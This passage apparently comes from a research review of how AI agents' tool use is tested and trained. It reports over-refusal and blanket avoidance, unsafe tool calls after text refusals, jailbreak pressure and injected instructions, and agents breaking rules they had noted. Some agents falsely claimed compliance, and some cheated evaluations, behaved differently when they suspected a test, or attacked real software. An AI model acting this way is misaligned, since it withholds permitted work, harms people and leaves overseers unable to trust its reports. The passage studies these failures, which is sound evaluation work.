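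### Matched pairs and blanket refusal

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but with nothing added it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An agent that never called a tool would get a perfect score on any test that counts only forbidden calls.

Matched pairs prevent this. The tester writes two cases that differ in a single detail, and this detail determines whether the call is permitted. In one version of the refund task, for example, the eligibility check returns "eligible", and in the other it returns "not eligible". Let a be the share of permitted cases in which the agent makes the call, and b the share of forbidden cases in which it does. Its ability to tell them apart is

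D = a − b.

An agent that always refuses has a = b = 0, and one that always calls the tool has a = b = 1, so both get D = 0. Only an agent whose calls depend on the detail can get a D close to 1.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a related test in which the agent faces both options at once. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a security benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions. A program checks every call against rules derived from a written policy. One rule allows money to go only to a recipient whom the user has named or who appears in the account's history. Yu trained a model to prefer its own compliant runs to runs cut off just after a forbidden call.

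Yu then took 41 points from recorded runs at which the model could call a tool with either a permitted target or a forbidden one. The table shows how many times each model chose each option.

| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |

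The trained models made some permitted calls, so they learned something more selective than refusing every call. But when they stopped making a forbidden call, they usually made no call at all, and only a few times made the permitted one instead. All ten of the 8B model's permitted calls sent money, scheduled a payment or sent an email. It never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, even when doing so was permitted. Some of the contexts also overlapped with the 8B model's training data, but none overlapped with the 4B model's.

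Yu traces part of this avoidance to the training data, since a model can't learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses of a tool from forbidden uses alone. No compliant run in the training data contained a legitimate payment, and on new tasks the trained model's permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Examples of both kinds of use aren't always enough, because the model also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, despite 25 legitimate examples. The rules were also sometimes wrong. For example, the program refused a calendar entry the user had asked for because its list of request words lacked "add".

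The training carried over only partly to other tools. A model trained on banking and travel tasks broke the rules in 16.7% of runs on office tasks, compared with 34.8% before training. Most of the improvement came from tools that were also in the travel tasks. The share of runs with forbidden emails fell from 16.1% to zero. The training tasks had no file deletions, and the share of runs with forbidden deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

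In an airline benchmark, a model given similar training made no changes to any booking in 60 simulations, yet it passed 31.7% of them, while the untrained model passed 21.7%. Presumably the right outcome in many of these tasks was to change nothing. A tester who looked only at violations and task success would have missed this complete avoidance and judged the training a clear improvement.

### Refusals in text and unsafe calls

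A model may decline a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 2,304 prompts in groups of three. Each group presents the same request in plain conversation, to an agent with tools, and to that agent with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The requests concern finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checks the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without an approval ticket.

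The main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation:

Δ = (requests refused in text but followed by an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in text).

A model that seldom refuses therefore can't raise or lower its Δ that way.

| Model | Refused in text (%) | Δ, ordinary request (%) | Δ, added pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
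| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Command R's low figure partly reflects how seldom it used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The agent prompts also named specific tools, unlike the conversational ones, so the gap could come from the new wording as well as from the tools. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the gap for every model, but Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in text.

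Gupta and colleagues then looked for a refusal signal in the models' internal activity. For each model, they averaged the activity over harmful conversational prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction, and they used the strength of activity along it as the refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

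But when the researchers restored the signal to the strength it has in conversation, they prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, though 90% in Gemma. Most of these calls were prevented because the model called no tool at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls it still made were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, a stronger setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless tool use. The signal thus mainly makes models less likely to call any tool, and someone who tests only harmful requests could mistake this for better judgement about which calls are allowed.

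### Warnings that the facts do not support

Agents can also hold back for a bad reason. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, placed false warnings in documents and other material the agent would read during its task. One warning was of an "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD", although the official records showed no such hold. The right response was to check the records if necessary and then finish the task. Across 51 pairs of tasks, Xiao counted how often an agent completed the original task but failed the version with the warning.

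With an ordinary prompt, the false warning stopped Gemini 3 Flash in 9.8% of pairs. When the prompt told the model to put caution first, the rate rose to 86.3%, though the model still completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning. A developer who tested the cautious Gemini agent only on those tasks would have missed the problem. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate from 21.6% to 64.7% and GPT-5.4's from 27.5% to 41.2%.

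Xiao also reversed the test by making the litigation hold real and varying how the document described it. One version gave an explicit warning, and the other stated the facts of the hold without warning language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back in all seven tasks with the warning and in none of the seven with the plain facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini differed in the same direction, but the differences could have been chance. In a second environment, which involved publishing documents, DeepSeek showed no difference and Gemini held back more often with the plain facts. The experiment shows that restraint can depend more on warning language than on the hold itself, but it had too few tasks to show how common this is.

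These two experiments vary the facts and the wording separately, and a tester could do the same with refunds. An agent that understands the eligibility rule should refuse a refund when a neutral sentence in the order record shows that the check failed. It should issue the refund when the check passed, even if a stranger's note in capital letters claims otherwise.

### Knowing a rule and obeying it

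An agent may break a rule because it never noticed it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) largely excludes this explanation. In its 97 office scenarios, an agent can't fully complete its task without breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. The rule appears either in an internal document or in the user's instruction. Another version has no rule and permits the same action, which reveals agents that are too cautious.

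The researchers ran 12 open models with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, the prompt told the agent to see the task through, and if the agent stopped early, the software sent it a message to keep working, up to six times. Each message made clear that it came from the software, not the user.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure (%) | Violations with pressure (%) |
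|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| User's instruction | 4.7 | 8.5 |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, a tool result had included the rule before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had a language model read a sample of runs. In 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted. The sample was limited to tasks on which the agent broke the rule only under pressure, so the share among all violations could differ.

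In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked one of its two signatures. An internal document reserved an exceptional payment route for payments that the bank had returned. The agent noted this restriction but used the route anyway. When the user stated the same rule, the agent did not use the route in any of the six messages. It could evidently apply the rule, but its calls in the first run did not depend on it. The agent therefore fails the criterion of understanding used for other norms, even though it noted the rule correctly.

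Many agents thus gave too little authority to a legitimate document, while agents in the experiments with poisoned tool descriptions gave too much to a stranger's text. Part of the difference between documents and user instructions may instead arise because the user's instruction made it explicit that the rule covered the case at hand, whereas with a document rule the agent had to work that out from its tools.

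Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of tasks, while GLM 5.3 did so in 1.0%. Users also could not rely on an agent's account of what it had done. In 12 of 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied.

None of these models was proprietary, but leading models show a similar gap between recognising a rule and obeying it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five sometimes broke the limits of their task. Some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong in less than half of cases.

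### Rules that an agent has to discover

Some agents would follow a rule if they knew it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates learning a norm from following it, using a simulated world with places such as a cafe and a post office. A newcomer has its own errand to run, while a community of scripted characters enforces a hidden norm, such as a ban on one of the exits. The newcomer can physically break the norm, but a red cross then marks it as an offender. The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from training. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer performs new errands in which the shortest route always breaks the norm.

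GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errands without a violation in 44.0% of tests. When the researchers told it the norm, the figure rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. In Unfinished-Bench, the agents had usually read the rule, and they failed by not obeying it. A test that reports only violations cannot distinguish these two problems, and a clearer document would solve only the first.

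NormGym also has a control that could be used in tests of tool use. A newcomer could succeed by imitating whatever the others do, without knowing which behaviour the community enforces. Li and colleagues therefore took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an extra habit that nobody required or punished. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. Simple imitation can't easily explain this, though the habit did interfere with the other two norms. The control covers only one model, on norms chosen because that model had already followed them perfectly.

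A tester could give the refund agent records of past refunds in which staff always ran the eligibility check and added a thank-you note, although the shop's documentation required only the check. The user would then ask for the shortest possible procedure. If the agent ran the check but skipped the note, it would have distinguished the rule from the custom. If it treated both as required, its earlier compliance may have been imitation.

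### When an agent suspects a test

All of these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way under test as it would in real use, which has become harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may reason and act differently.

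Some evidence links a model's suspicion that it is being tested to particular choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states and judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

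Suspecting a test could make an agent follow rules more closely or less closely. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents weigh honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, distinguishes agents that only call a situation a test from those that reason about its purpose. In one of its examples, an agent infers that the test probably requires it to keep certain information private. Such an agent may look more scrupulous than it is. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of an incident in which OpenAI's agents overstepped the bounds of their tasks, describes a GLM 5.2 agent that decided its capability was being tested and so tried methods outside its permitted scope. The researchers think that suspicion affected their results but was not the main cause of the behaviour.

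A model's stated suspicion that it is in a simulation may also be an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

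Renaming tools might make an agent suspect that it is being tested, because real software seldom has tools called z1 or tool_17. The agent could then become more careful and hide a dependence on names, or take the task less seriously and fail for that reason. A brief literature search found no study that measures whether artificial tool names have these effects, though one may exist. A tester could compare meaningless names with unfamiliar but plausible ones, such as reimburse_purchase, and record how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test. This would still miss suspicion that the agent doesn't write down.

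### Changing the rule and the interface together

An agent could pass a renaming test and a permission test separately and still fail when both changes occur at once. For example, it might run the eligibility check only when the tool is named issue_refund. A tester could detect this by running the matched pair twice, once with the familiar name and once with a new one, and comparing the two values of D.

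Suppose an agent using the tool under its familiar name issues the refund in 95% of permitted cases and 5% of forbidden ones, so D = 0.90. If the new name only makes the agent less likely to use the tool, the rates might fall to 60% and 3%, giving D = 0.57. If the agent's ability to apply the rule depends on the old name, the rates might instead be 95% and 70%, giving D = 0.25. These invented figures show why the tester should report both rates as well as D. In the first case the agent needs help with the interface, but in the second it has started issuing refunds that the rule forbids.

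Of the studies described above, Parkinson and colleagues' study comes closest to this design because it combines a stated norm with changes to the tool descriptions. In their experiment, though, a weaker tool is the right choice in every condition, so the norm never turns a correct call into an incorrect one. Yu's test has permitted and forbidden targets but does not change the tools' names. It remains unclear whether any single experiment has varied both the rule and the interface.

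## Training experiments on shortcuts and varied interfaces

Researchers who train an agent themselves know what that stage of training contained, and they can change the training data as well as alter the agent's tools afterwards. They can plant a misleading pattern in the data and see whether the agent learns it, or vary the data and see whether a habit disappears. They can also leave one kind of change out of training and then test the agent on it.

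### Planting a shortcut

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agent could search the web, which helps with factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with maths. In each run, they attached one irrelevant cue to either every factual question or every maths problem. The cues for factual questions were a source label reading "WEB_INDEX_742", the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The cues for maths problems were the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag "CODE".

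None of the cues indicates whether a question needs a tool. To measure a cue's effect, the researchers gave the agent each test question with and without it and compared the search rates:

ΔSearch = P(search | question with cue) − P(search | same question without cue).

The table gives search rates on maths problems, where searching doesn't help, for agents that had seen the cue only on factual questions.

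| Cue in training | Harder maths, no cue (%) | Harder maths, cue (%) | Easier maths, no cue (%) | Easier maths, cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "WEB_INDEX_742" | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Answer tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |

For agents trained without any cue, ΔSearch was at most 1.8 points, so the habit came from the planted pattern. A test of final answers could easily miss the habit. On the easier problems, the "WEB_INDEX_742" label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could ignore what it found.

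The programming cues didn't create a comparable habit. They raised the rate of Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the rate rose about as much in agents trained without cues. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that a cue becomes tied to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well.

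When the cues were swapped, programming cues attached to factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that a cue works better when its meaning suits the tool. But the instruction about answer tags had one of the largest effects, even though it has no obvious connection with searching. With only two tools and one training run per cue, the experiment can't separate skill with a tool from other differences between searching and programming. If the conclusion holds, a shop should test its agent most closely on the tools the agent has practised most.

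The shortcut also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with factual questions. In further runs with the answer tags, the researchers varied the share of cue-bearing training examples that called for a search. On the harder maths problems, ΔSearch was 21.7 points at 100%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. The threshold may differ for other cues, but here the shortcut was prevented when 30% of the cue-bearing examples were counterexamples. By analogy, an agent might not learn to assume cents if a third of the refund tools in its training used dollars.

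To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. ΔSearch then fell to 0.3 points or less. However, they report this result only for maths problems, where the agent almost stopped searching, so it doesn't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

### Hiding names during training

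Most other remedies change the training data instead of the reward. Function masking stops a model from relying on one possible shortcut, the tool's name. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of tools and arguments with random strings during training and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised default values and stated them in the argument descriptions. A model could then identify the right tool only from its description.

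When tested on tools with random names, the resulting model, Hammer, lost much less accuracy than xLAM, which was trained on much of the same data without masking. This comparison provides little evidence about understanding, because Hammer had been trained on random names.

Tests with ordinary names are more informative. Two models built from the same 7-billion-parameter base differed mainly in whether they were trained with Lin and colleagues' method. The one that was had an average F1 score of 0.75 across five test sets, compared with 0.68 for the other, xLAM. Masking may not explain the whole gain, because Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which no available tool was suitable. They had found that as a model got better at choosing tools, it got worse at recognising when not to call any.

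When the researchers masked a larger share of examples, a small model learned its training benchmark more slowly but did better on a different one. Evidently, some of what it learned quickly with less masking was tied to names.

A mask hides only names, so other habits, such as always entering cents, can survive it.

### Adding runs in which something goes wrong

Lv and colleagues proposed PAFT (perturbation-augmented fine-tuning) as a remedy after their OpenAgent experiments. It replaces 30% of the recorded training runs with altered ones. Some contain a surprising tool result, such as a notice that a value is out of date, followed by the right correction. Others end in a fatal error, and the model learns to say that the task can't be done. The rest have reworded tool names and documentation.

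The researchers trained models with each kind of alteration separately and with all three together. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with unaltered tools and the share of impossible tasks that the model declined. The accuracy figures are on a different scale from the earlier OpenAgent figures, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Training | Familiar tool forbidden | Error names a new tool | Order reversed | Impossible tasks declined (%) |
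|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Surprising results only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded definitions only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Training on each kind of alteration mainly fixed the failure that resembled it. Training on fatal errors hardly helped with a redirected call, and training on surprising results hardly helped with refusals. A model that had learned the reason for heeding a tool's results would presumably have improved on both kinds of failure.

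Rewording is the exception. It taught the model to ignore irrelevant changes, but it also helped when a description forbade a tool's familiar use and when the order of calls was reversed, even though both changes affect the correct call and neither was part of the rewording. Part of the gain on reversed orders may have come from better handling of the new names in that test. The forbidden tools kept their names, so new names can't explain the gain there, and the model had probably learned to pay more attention to descriptions.

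### Randomising the interface

Robotics researchers often train a robot in many randomly varied simulations to prepare it for unfamiliar conditions in the real world. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to tool use in a method called ToolRL-DR. They took an existing RL recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its ordinary examples with altered ones, using changes such as typing errors, rival tools and misleading claims about cost. They left runtime errors such as timeouts out of the training to test whether it would transfer to them.

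Accuracy on unaltered tasks was almost the same with both kinds of training, at about 64%. Misleading claims about cost or speed lowered accuracy by 45.0 percentage points for the original model and 33.1 for the new one. Runtime errors, which the new model's training did not include, lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the original model and 23.1 for the new one, a loss about 27% smaller.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement on runtime errors to persistence, so it may have little to do with understanding the errors. The original model gave up without making another call in 47.0% of its failures on these tests, compared with 34.2% for the new model. Persistence is the right response to a timeout, but one of the six errors was a message that the caller lacked authorisation. The benchmark gave full marks for repeating the correct call there too, although an agent that has been refused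 access should often stop.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on the same kind of change it is tested on. They trained two models on equally large sets of altered examples, only one of which included misleading claims about cost and speed, and then tested both on such claims. The original model scored 18.8%, the model trained without misleading claims 23.0%, and the model trained with them 30.3%. A little over a third of the improvement therefore transferred from other kinds of change, and the rest came from training on the kind used in the test.

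### Penalising different choices between equivalent tools

ToolRL-DR scores a model separately on each version of an interface. The model can do well by learning a different shortcut for each version, because its reward doesn't require it to treat equivalent tools alike. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) adds this requirement through Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR).

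CIPR first gives every tool and argument a neutral name, so that forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02), but leaves the descriptions unchanged. When the agent is in use, a program applies the same renaming and translates the agent's calls back, so the model never receives the original names.

The researchers then create a second version of the interface. They add a degraded copy of every tool, which is either described as slower or deprecated or lacks an argument that the task needs. They also give all the tools new neutral names and put them in a new order. Because they know which tools correspond, they can compare the model's choices between versions.

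Let p(a) be the probability that the model takes action a with the first version, and p′(a) the probability that it takes the equivalent action with the second. An action is a call to one of the tools or a reply without a call. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_a p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)].

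It is zero when the probabilities agree. Training minimises the total loss

L = L_task + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout,

where L_task measures performance on the task, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. KL_rescore keeps one written response fixed, changes only the neutral names in it, and averages the divergence over each point where the model chose an action. KL_rollout lets the model write new responses for the version with twins, since extra tools may call for different reasoning, and compares the average probabilities. In both, p serves as a fixed target, so the penalty pushes p′ towards p and not the other way round.

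For example, suppose an order has passed its eligibility check and the agent has two tools, one that issues refunds and one that checks eligibility. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | First version, p | Renamed version, p′ |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the refund | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Check eligibility again | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Call no tool | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With natural logarithms, the penalty is

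0.60 log(0.60/0.90) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.08) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.32.

Suppose the second version also contains a deprecated twin of the refund tool. The model gives the twin a probability of 0.10, the real refund tool 0.80, and the other two actions 0.08 and 0.02. The twin doesn't exist in the first version, so p is zero there, and the method substitutes a tiny number to keep the logarithm finite. If that number is 10⁻¹², the penalty is about 2.4, so giving the twin even a small probability raises the penalty sharply.

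The penalty depends only on whether the model's choices agree, so a model that wrongly repeated the eligibility check every time would receive no penalty. The model has to learn the right choice from the task itself. The penalty also does not cover tool arguments, so it would not stop an agent from entering 2500 when the documented unit is dollars.

### Results on changes held out of training

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on 2,501 requests with 13 kinds of change absent from training. Some changes added typing errors or distractor tools. In the others, a cheaper or faster equivalent appeared under a new name, so the familiar name now belonged to the worse tool. The request either asked for the better option or only asked the agent to describe the tools first, without stating a preference. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

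| Model and training | Names shown | Unchanged | Typing errors and distractors | Preference stated | No preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary RL | Original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary RL | Neutral | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, varied interfaces | Neutral | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR | Neutral | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
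| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary RL | Original | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary RL | Neutral | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, varied interfaces | Neutral | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CIPR | Neutral | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

CIPR did better than varied interfaces alone in every column, but the penalty contributed only a small part of the improvement. When the request stated a preference, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose by 24.3 points, of which 16.7 came from neutral names, 5.5 from varied interfaces and 2.1 from the penalty. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gains.

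The speed tests were also closer to the training than they seem, because some of the degraded twins were described as slower and training counted a call to a twin as wrong. With no stated preference, the penalty improved Qwen2.5-3B's choice of faster tools by almost 5 points, but its choice of cheaper tools by less than 1 point. Qwen3.5-4B, however, improved slightly more on cost than on speed, so the resemblance to training doesn't explain all the gains.

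CIPR protects an agent from misleading names mainly by hiding them. Training did not teach the Qwen2.5-3B model to trust a description over a familiar name. In tests with a stated preference, the trained model chose correctly 28.7% of the time when it saw the original names, compared with 60.5% when it saw neutral names in the same tool order.

The researchers also applied CIPR to AgentLM-7B, the shopping agent from the PIPE renaming experiments, where replacing "search" and "click" with "find" and "press" had cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. After CIPR training, it scored 76.0 with these synonyms, although the training had used only neutral names. When "search" and "click" were swapped with each other, it scored zero both before and after training.

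CIPR was less successful on other benchmarks. On tau2-bench's retail tasks, the interface changes lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by an average of 1.0 point after CIPR and 2.7 points after ordinary RL. But the CIPR-trained model scored 9.4 points lower on the unchanged interface, so it was still the weaker agent even with the changes. On RoTBench's corrupted tools, the CIPR-trained model scored 39.7% with neutral names, while the model trained on varied interfaces without the penalty scored 49.0%.

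Tajdini and colleagues also compared the errors that Qwen3.5-4B made after ordinary RL and after CIPR when no preference was stated. After CIPR, the model called the costlier or slower tool far less often, while its rate of wrong arguments barely changed, as expected. It also made no call on 388 more of the 30,012 altered requests than it did after ordinary RL. A model can be consistent across two interfaces by calling no tool in either, and the same kind of avoidance appeared in training on permission rules.

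### Why a test proves less after training on it

Varied training may teach an agent the norm or only a larger set of patterns that covers the tests. In the earlier Bayesian example, a pass on the changed-unit test brought a tester's confidence to 89%, because a pattern-matcher had only a 10% chance of passing. If a developer then trains the agent on many tools that switch between cents and dollars, a pattern-matcher might pass 70% of the time by linking the word "dollars" to a smaller number. A pass would bring the tester's confidence to only 55%. The agent may be better at its job and may even have learned to read units, but the tester can no longer use this test to show that it reads them.

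Variation can also replace one shortcut with another. In one of Tajdini and colleagues' comparison runs, each training example had a single added tool instead of a full set of shuffled twins. The model learned to choose by position: it chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came before its costlier equivalent and 16.5% when it came after. A test that always listed the right tool first would have shown a clear improvement over ordinary RL.

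The best evidence therefore comes from holding out a whole kind of change. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one set of tools in 31 equivalent ways. Some versions merged many tools into one or split one into several. Others renamed tools or spread one action over several calls. A program converted the calls back to the original actions, so the tasks stayed the same. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models, while splitting tools did little harm.

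Training Qwen3-4B on several versions improved it on those versions and on new combinations of the same changes, but not on new kinds of change. The lack of improvement on new kinds of change favours the view that training adds patterns. Zhou and colleagues found some transfer to a new kind of change, but their kinds were more alike. Rival tools and misleading costs affect which tool the agent picks from a list, while merging and splitting tools change what counts as a single call. RL produced its gains without harming the model's performance on other versions, whereas SFT harmed it.

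*AgentLTL* tested transfer for procedural rules, such as running one tool before another. Its reward combined the share of rules an agent obeyed, weighted by importance, with the correctness of the answer and the similarity of its calls to a model solution. After RL on 300 short examples, Qwen3-4B improved by 38 points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on held-out tasks. One held-out set used two procedures absent from training, and another used familiar procedures with new tool names. Neither set combined new procedures with new tool names, and one of the new procedures required choosing a branch, as some training procedures did. The gains show that the model did more than memorise complete sequences, but it could have assembled the new ones from familiar parts.

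Some training methods deliberately use similarities between tools. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to represent calls to tools with the same function in similar ways, so that experience with one tool guides its use of another. This raised success on AppWorld tasks unlike those in training by up to 10.71 points. But a refund tool that takes amounts in cents and one that takes them in dollars also share a function, so experience with one could mislead the agent about the other.

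If an agent has trained on renamed tools and changed units, a tester could change something else, such as by requiring a manager's approval before a refund instead of an eligibility check. The correct sequence of calls would then differ from the original and from any sequence rewarded in training. To choose such a change, testers need to know what the training covered. For commercial models, they would need developers to disclose which kinds of change they trained on, because anyone can add a published test such as PIPE to a training set.

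## Measurements of internal states during tool use

When training on similar tests has made an agent's tool calls less informative, researchers with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal states before it writes a call.

### Probes and steering

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these activations. To build one for the refund tool, a researcher could record activations for many prompts, half documenting the amount in cents and half in dollars, and train the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe then identifies the unit in new prompts, the activations contain that information.

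The model may still not use it. The word "dollars" is in the prompt, so it probably leaves some trace in the activations even if the agent goes on to enter 2500 out of habit. To find out whether the information matters, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the call changes. Steering does this by adding a vector, often the difference between two averages:

d = (average activations with dollars) − (average activations with cents)

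h → h + αd

To test whether a direction d affects an agent's tool calls, a researcher can replace h with h + αd, where h is the list of activations at one layer and token, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose that adding d to a prompt about cents makes the agent enter 25 instead of 2500, while a random vector of the same length has no effect. Changing the activations along d then influences the amount, but the researcher still has to check that d does more than make the digits "25" more likely. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another.

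### Reading and switching the choice of tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a model's activations to predict and steer its choice of tool. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three example requests, taken just before the model would write the tool's name. They predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average most similar to that request's activations, and steered the model from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' averages.

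On a public benchmark, predictions from three instruction-tuned models' activations identified the right tool for 53–74% of requests. A small text-comparison program given only the request, without the tool list, was correct for 81%. The predictions alone therefore show little, because the activations may have reflected only the topic of the request.

Steering gives stronger evidence. In a test of eight models with 15 invented tools, such as get_weather and play_music, steering switched the call to the chosen target in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Many of the failures occurred because steering changed only the first token of the model's answer, so it could not choose among the four tools whose names began with "get".

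At the last layer, steering worked mainly by raising the score of the target's name. But about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B, the steering vector switched 125 pairs, while a vector built only to raise the name's score switched 45. Part of the choice therefore happens before the model selects a word.

Wu and colleagues did not test tools known to be absent from the models' training. On real interfaces from ToolBench, steering usually moved the call to the right category, such as finance, but reached the right tool in only 23–37% of pairs. Giving the 15 tools anonymous names reduced successful switches to two or fewer out of 210. All the anonymous names began with "tool_", and the steering edit couldn't distinguish them, so this result doesn't show that steering fails on unfamiliar tools.

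In the first of two further tests that bear more directly on names, the researchers gave airline tools anonymous labels and then reassigned every label to a different tool. Probes trained to predict the next tool under one set of labels were about as accurate under the other, with accuracies of 57–89% across five models. The activations therefore carried information about the next tool that didn't depend on its label. But there were only 24 to 59 test examples per model, and the probe results don't show that the models used this information.

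In the second, the researchers shuffled readable names among the functions. In five of seven models, steering followed the name in the current tool list rather than the name a reader would expect for the function. Those models had evidently connected each function with its new name.

A correct call needs the right arguments as well as the right tool. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B towards the stock-price tool after a request to set an alarm, it looked up Apple's shares, which had nothing to do with the request. They also tried to change an argument from Tokyo to Paris, but failed in all 30 trials. They edited only the activations just before the tool's name, so a later edit might have worked. As it stands, the method can't show whether an agent represents a refund's unit.

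### A direction for calling any tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent decides whether to call a tool at all, using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a file-writing tool when the request began with a verb such as "write", and answered in text when it began with one such as "discuss". The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, and averaged the difference in activations over 300 of them.

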